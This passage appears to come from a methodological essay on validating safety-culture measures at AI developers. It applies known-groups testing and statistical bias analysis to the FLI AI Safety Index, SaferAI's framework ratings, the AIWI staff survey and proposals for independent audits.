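Reputation can still play a part in validation. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a rough criterion can help investigators find an instrument that turns out to be better than the criterion, which they call the "bootstraps" effect.

Their example is temperature. People first judged it by touch, and nothing about a column of mercury makes it an obvious measure of how hot something feels. Four discoveries made the thermometer the better judge:

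- The mercury rose when things felt hotter.
- Different observers agreed on the reading.
- The readings revealed regular patterns. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading.
- The kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why the mercury expanded.

After that, if the thermometer and somebody's hand disagreed, people had good reason to believe the thermometer.

Intelligence tests have a similar history. Psychologists first valued Binet's test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements, and would have discarded it if they hadn't. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would check for errors in the testing and then look for something that had lowered the child's achievement or distorted the teachers' opinions.

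Reputation could serve as a first standard for safety climate, as touch did for temperature. An investigator would start with developers or teams that most informed people expect to differ, and drop any instrument that couldn't separate them at all. Better evidence would later replace reputation as the standard. This is a strong defence of imperfect labels, and it explains why Zohar, and Díaz and Cabrera, were right to try expert judgement first.

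But mercury in a thermometer expands by the same amount whatever people believe about the temperature of the water, while employees who answer questions about their company have often read the same articles as the experts who label it. The bootstraps argument therefore deals with the first error in the model, wrong labels, but not with the second unless the investigator finds evidence that can't be influenced by reputation.

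The thermometer's second advantage, agreement between observers, isn't enough for that reason. The third is more useful. Climate scores should be related to what people do, and more closely than reputation is. Suppose that, across many teams, reputation correlates 0.6 with climate scores and 0.4 with the share of required safety checks that a team completes. If climate scores were related to completed checks only through reputation, the two would correlate 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If they actually correlate 0.5, the partial correlation, which controls for reputation, is:

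(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.4²)) ≈ 0.35

The scores would then contain information about behaviour that reputation does not. But an investigator would need about 60 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of that size. The test could therefore work by comparing teams inside large developers, but not by comparing six developers.

Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, tried to provide evidence of this kind at a packaging plant with 540 staff. They argue that differences between groups of staff are not enough, because questionnaires are meant to discriminate between people and nearly all show such differences. They compared scores on a modified version of Zohar's questionnaire with observations by 48 trained employees, who watched their colleagues for 10 to 20 minutes a day and ticked off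 safe behaviours on a checklist. A behaviour counted as safe only if everyone in the workgroup was doing it safely.

Workers' views of the importance of safety training predicted how safely people behaved. Cooper and Phillips had expected no such link, so they can't have simply found what they were looking for. But the questionnaire had seven scales, and one of them might have predicted behaviour by chance. A year later, changes in climate scores correlated 0.56 with changes in behaviour. That is a strong relationship if real, but it was not statistically significant.

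Zohar and Luria's later study of 401 factory work groups is better evidence, because it was much larger and used observers to check behaviour. Studies of building sites support the same conclusion. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, Dedobbeleer and Béland found in 1991, using evidence from both workers and superintendents, that climate scores at nine Maryland sites were related to the sites' objective characteristics. A Finnish study of 16 sites later found similar results using measurements of the work environment.

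For aviation, O'Connor and colleagues suggest using data that airlines already collect through voluntary safety reports and recordings from aircraft. The recordings are especially useful because they capture a badly flown approach regardless of the airline's reputation for safety. The closest equivalents at an AI developer would be automatic logs of whether teams ran required tests before a launch, how long known faults stayed open and who overrode a warning. With enough of this evidence, investigators could trust a climate score over a developer's reputation, as Cronbach and Meehl did with the three teachers.

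### Remedies and their limits

An investigator can rely less on reputation by grouping teams according to dated records of what they did. A team might go in the high group if, in the six months before the survey, it finished every required safety test before launch, and in the low group if it skipped or postponed any. The records need dates because they have to cover the period that staff have in mind when they answer.

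Internal logs are usually a better basis for labeling groups than public announcements, because publicized conduct becomes part of a developer's reputation. For example, everyone at OpenAI could have read about its August 2026 security pause, so a label based on the pause would again draw on something that may also have influenced their answers. Someone who already admires one developer may also choose the records on which it does best, so the investigator should publish the rule for choosing records before anyone applies it.

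Blinding means that the people who assign labels don't see the scores, and the people who score interviews or documents don't see the labels. The labellers can give a sealed, dated copy of their decisions to an outsider before the survey starts, so that no one can change a label to fit an awkward result. But blinding doesn't make the labellers and scorers independent, because both may have read the same newspaper articles before the study. To reduce this problem, the labellers should work only from a file of evidence with company names removed.

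Removing names can help with interviews too. An assistant replaces the names of companies, products and executives in each transcript before the raters see it. Other details may still identify the company. A mention of a "long-term benefit trust", for example, points to Anthropic. The investigator can measure this by asking raters to guess the developer after they score each transcript. With six equally common developers, raters would be right about 17% of the time by chance, so if they are right 60% of the time, removing the names has largely failed.

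A better check is to give the same transcript to different raters with different company names, assigned at random. Suppose raters average 4.1 when they think the transcript comes from a developer with a good reputation and 3.6 when they think it comes from one with a bad reputation. The words are identical, so the difference of 0.5 is an estimate of the halo effect. The raters would need to know beforehand that some details might be false, and the method works only with transcripts that don't identify the real company. It also can't detect bias in what employees said, because they knew where they worked.

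Using several labels makes it less likely that one mistaken label decides the result. An investigator might group companies by legal structure, then by launch record, then by how former employees rank them. If the instrument separates the groups each time, an error specific to one label can't explain all the results. But the labels may all reflect the same reputation, especially if the people assigning them know the companies.

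Testing rival labels also gives the investigator more chances to find a favorable result. If each of four independent tests has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The investigator should therefore say in advance which comparison matters most.

The most informative cases are those where reputation and record disagree. With the same invented numbers as before, a good climate is worth 0.8 points, and reputation raises or lowers the answers by 0.2. If the records correctly identify the good climates, the average scores are:

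| | Good reputation | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Good record | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Bad record | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Among organisations whose reputation matches their record, those with good records score 1.2 higher than those with bad records (4.4 − 3.2). Where reputation and record disagree, the gap is 0.4 (4.0 − 3.6). Reputation bias widens the first gap and narrows the second by the same amount, so the average of the two gaps, 0.8, is the true difference in climate, and half the difference between them, 0.4, is the bias. If the questionnaire measured only reputation, organisations with a good record and a bad reputation would score lower than those with a bad record and a good reputation, and the investigator would see the problem at once.

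Such cases are hard to find because few people look for careful conduct at a company with a bad reputation, and publishing evidence of it may change that reputation. With only one developer in each cell of the table, any other difference between the developers could also explain the result. Mistakes in the records would make part of the climate difference look like reputation bias.

Comparing teams within one developer provides more cases and avoids part of the problem. Two product teams at the same company share its public reputation, so that reputation can't easily explain why one team rates its manager higher than the other. Staff may still know which teams and managers have a reputation among colleagues for being careful, but they also see what their own manager does every day, so they have less need to rely on what other people say.

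## What existing comparisons of AI developers show

A reader can use the existing comparisons of AI developers as known-groups tests, although nobody designed them for that purpose. This involves sorting the companies or respondents into groups, predicting which group should score higher, and checking the prediction against the results. The predicted group can easily score higher even when the comparison measures something other than safety culture.

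### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 covers nine developers. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven reviewers, six of them academics, gave the companies letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

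| Developer | Overall score | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.5 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 | No |
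| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.5 | No |

The overall score does not measure safety culture. The closest indicator in the index is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", which covers whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear and expect someone to act on them. A safety climate questionnaire would cover much the same topic. But reviewers grade whole domains, so this indicator has no score of its own.

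Reporting culture is one of four indicators in the governance domain, and the others cover company structure and whistleblowing policies. If a reviewer weighted the four equally, reporting culture would make up a quarter of the domain's one-sixth share, or about 4% of the overall score. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

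### The evidence on reporting culture

According to the institute's notes, good evidence would be at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of a company's staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. None of the nine companies' entries cites such a survey.

A company-wide threshold could also hide a problem among the people who matter most. If only 30% of a developer's 200 alignment staff agreed with the statement, but 75% of its 4,800 other employees did, the overall figure would be 73%. The company would pass even though most of the people who look for dangerous behaviour in its models were afraid to report it.

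The reviewers had news reports, court cases and companies' public statements rather than surveys. Some of this evidence concerns employees in other parts of the same corporate group. Google DeepMind's entry includes claims by a Google sales employee, which a judge dismissed, and by a former director at Google Cloud. Neither case shows much about whether DeepMind's researchers can speak up. Alibaba Cloud's entry concerns the parent company's treatment of an employee who reported a sexual assault in 2021. This is serious evidence about Alibaba, but it is old and unrelated to AI safety.

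OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, but the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished dissent.

The absence of cases is even harder to interpret. The institute found no reports of retaliation, leaks or disputed non-disclosure agreements at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. This could mean that staff there feel safe, that they are too frightened to complain, or that journalists pay these companies less attention. Smaller companies are also more likely to have no reported cases simply because they have fewer employees. If each employee had a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of ending up in a reported case, a company with 200 staff would have a 90% chance of a year without one, but a company with 5,000 would have only an 8% chance. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of reports, with some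 finding little to evaluate and others noting that no incidents had come to light.

Anthropic also had no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation cases since the summer 2025 edition, but it got a B for governance and the other three companies got an F. The difference must come mainly from other evidence, such as Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy, its legal structure and its 2024 decision to stop using non-disparagement clauses (agreements not to criticise the company) when employees leave.

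The reviewers looked beyond written policies. Meta's policy scored 4.7 out of 10, not far behind the leaders, but the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. However, the reviewers knew which company they were grading, and most had also graded the previous edition, so a halo effect could have influenced any of the grades.

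### Four labels that all seem to work

In April 2026, the institute sent each company a survey about its safety practices, including 16 questions on whistleblowing. The five companies that answered hold the top five places. None of the other 125 ways to choose five of the nine companies gives as large a gap in average score, so a permutation test gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008.

By that standard, answering a survey is an excellent label for a known-groups test. But other labels also work:

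| Label | Developers in the expected high group | Places | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | 1 to 5 | 1/126 ≈ 0.008 |
| Reported to the G7's voluntary scheme for AI transparency | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1 to 3 | 1/84 ≈ 0.01 |
| American-owned | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1 to 4, and 7 | 3/126 ≈ 0.02 |
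| Founded around safety | Anthropic, OpenAI | 1 and 2 | 1/36 ≈ 0.03 |

These p-values exaggerate the evidence because the labels were chosen after the scores were known. But they show that someone who believed any of the four explanations could report a significant result.

Disclosure could be related to the scores in several ways, most directly because the index rewards it. Answering the survey and reporting to the G7 are two of the 37 indicators. Survey answers also fill gaps that would otherwise count against a company. When the institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 points, it gave a zero wherever it had no information. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its internal one in the survey and scored 5.6. Alibaba, which has a public code of ethics but didn't answer the survey, scored 0.5.

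This effect is probably too small to explain the whole ranking. If Google DeepMind's governance grade had dropped from a C− (1.7) to an F without the survey, its overall score would have fallen by 1.7/6, or 0.28, to 1.73, and it would still have ranked third. By comparison, the average gap between companies that answered the survey and those that didn't is 1.25 points. The total effect could be larger because the survey also supplied evidence for other domains. But the leaders had also published far more research and test results than the rest.

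Returning the survey doesn't guarantee credit on every indicator. Z.ai returned it but skipped the whistleblowing questions and scored 0.0 on that indicator. Overall, it finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a company's grade by a single step, such as from a C to a C+, the company's overall score would change by about 0.0125 (0.3 points divided by four reviewers and six domains). A slightly different grade from one reviewer could therefore have put Z.ai below Alibaba Cloud, and the companies that returned the survey would no longer all have outscored those that didn't.

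Good practices may also make a company more likely to answer surveys, because it has more to gain from describing them. Or a third factor, such as a large policy staff, may lead a company both to adopt better practices and to answer surveys.

xAI seems to offer a test of these explanations, since it answered the previous survey but not this one and fell from fourth place to seventh. But reviewers also criticised xAI for sexual images generated by its chatbot, Grok, and for large gaps in its testing, so its fall can't show what the missing survey cost it. A better test would be to give half of the reviewers, chosen at random, the evidence without the survey answers. The difference between the two halves' grades would estimate how much the answers are worth.

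Founding purpose is even harder to isolate than disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only developers in the index founded around safety, are both American, both answered the survey and both have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most serious risks from their models. The fairest comparison is with the other two companies that share all three traits, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47 and the other two 1.67. That gap is large, but there are only six ways to choose two of the four companies, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The gap could also arise because Google and Meta are long-established advertising companies.

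Some explanations can't be separated with these data, whatever statistical method is used. For example, the five American-owned companies are the same five that have published a safety framework, so either fact could explain their higher scores.

Company size is hard to define, because Google DeepMind could count as a separate laboratory or as part of Google. Larger companies have more people to write policies, publish research and answer surveys, so they could score higher because they disclose more, even if their staff are no more careful.

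The index can compare developers, but it has no data on teams. To validate a culture measure, an investigator would also need a separate score for reporting culture and some evidence from employees.

### Written promises about culture

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI that gave xAI high marks for culture, does have a separate culture score. The study scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, three of which concern culture: the tone set by leaders, "risk culture" in daily work, and "speak-up culture". The culture score is the average of these three and makes up 2.5% of a company's total.

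The table shows the five companies that also appear in the AI Safety Index and compares their culture scores with the index's governance grades.

| Developer | Tone | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture score | Governance grade in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | B |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | C− |
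| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | D+ |

If both columns reflected safety culture, they should rank the companies in a similar order. Without xAI, the orders match exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But xAI is second in one ranking and last in the other. With xAI included, Spearman's rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × 24) = 0.4

The disagreement arises because SaferAI scored only what the frameworks promise. xAI got 50% for tone partly because its framework states that it "seriously considers safety and security". The study notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although xAI promised in its framework to share such results. The scores could not reflect this because the study's method takes the frameworks at face value.

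Scores based on documents can also depend on which document a company puts a promise in. OpenAI got 25% for speak-up culture because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise to protect people who use it from retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in a separate policy, which gives its employees the same protection. The Future of Life Institute gave that policy 10 out of 10 for its provisions against retaliation.

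A company can also raise its score by rewriting the document. Meta got 0% for speak-up culture, but in April 2026 it published a new framework in which it promises confidential reporting and protection from retaliation. Under SaferAI's rules, that text should earn a much higher score. Yet Meta's staff could have been just as afraid to speak up right after publication as before it, especially if they knew about the legal action against Wynn-Williams.

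A written promise is still a plausible cause of good safety culture. Employees who have one may feel safer raising a concern, and California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. An investigator could predict that staff will be more willing to report problems at companies that have made such promises, but testing this requires a separate measure of willingness, because using the promise as the measure would assume the prediction is true.

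The scores don't clearly separate developers by founding purpose either. Anthropic and OpenAI average 41.5% for culture, compared with 24.3% for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Two of the ten ways to choose two of these five companies give a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 0.2.

Another problem is that SaferAI, as the study discloses, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company, and then gave G42 90% for speak-up culture, the same score as Anthropic. The score may be fair, since G42's framework promises anonymous reporting, but the graders probably agree with the people who wrote it about what a good framework contains. An investigator using these data should leave G42 out or ask someone else to score it.

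Like the index, SaferAI's study allows comparisons only between companies. It shows how their written promises differ, but not whether employees believe them.

### Evidence from people who work at developers

The nonprofit AIWI is collecting some of this missing evidence. Its survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core section takes about five minutes, and an optional extension adds another ten. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff can use. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey.

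AIWI refuses to rank companies, which gives loyal or angry staff one less reason to slant their answers for or against their employer. But this also means AIWI doesn't plan to publish the comparison that a known-groups test needs.

The option to leave out one's employer could also distort any comparison that someone else made with the data. Suppose that 20% of staff at one developer and 50% at another fear retaliation, and that 20% of fearful people name their employer, compared with 60% of the others. At the first developer, the share of fearful people among those who name it is:

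(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 8%

The same calculation gives 25% for the second developer. The measured gap is 17 percentage points instead of the true 30, because the people who are most afraid are the least likely to name their employer. An investigator could check for this problem by testing whether people who don't name their employer report more fear than those who do.

AIWI also has to verify that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It relies on how it recruits them, trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and checks for suspicious patterns. This is a reasonable compromise, but AIWI promises "no metadata collection" while also saying that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean only that it doesn't record anything that could identify them, but a nervous employee might notice the contradiction and abandon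 the survey.

People with a concern also have more reason than others to answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey, so the results could show which barriers exist but would be a poor guide to how common they are. Comparing alignment teams with product teams would require respondents to state their team as well as their employer, but the topics AIWI lists include neither team nor job.

A 2023 survey compared the views of people inside and outside AI developers. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, and 51 responded. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), respondents from developers averaged 1.54, those from civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16.

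The statements were about what companies should do, so this result isn't evidence that developers have a good safety culture. Someone can strongly agree that developers should pause training when a model proves dangerous and also believe that their own employer never would. Respondents favoured pausing, which ranked sixteenth of the 50 practices, but by 2026 several leading developers had weakened their pledges to do it.

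The respondents also can't represent developers' staff as a whole, because Schuett and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of safety and governance. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 12 said they worked for a developer, 11 at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. The comparison may therefore be mostly between Google DeepMind's safety and governance experts and people elsewhere, and it provides no evidence about product teams.

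The groups differed significantly in their average over all 50 statements, but not on any single statement. If people at developers favour safety practices slightly more, small differences in the same direction could produce this pattern. But agreeing with a statement always meant favouring more precautions, so a slightly greater tendency to agree with statements in general would have the same effect.

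Independent audits could provide better data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information is not enough to judge a developer's safety. They propose letting outside auditors interview staff and see confidential material, including governance records. They list safety culture among the slow-changing things that auditors should examine in depth periodically, with extra reviews after serious incidents.

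An auditor with this access could interview alignment and product staff at several developers and obtain the launch records needed to label teams by what they did.

But audits won't automatically produce a known-groups test. Brundage and colleagues expect the public to see only summaries or redacted reports in some cases, and different auditors may ask different questions. To make the results comparable, auditors would have to agree on one interview guide and publish separate scores for each kind of team, at least where the teams are large enough to keep individuals from being identified.
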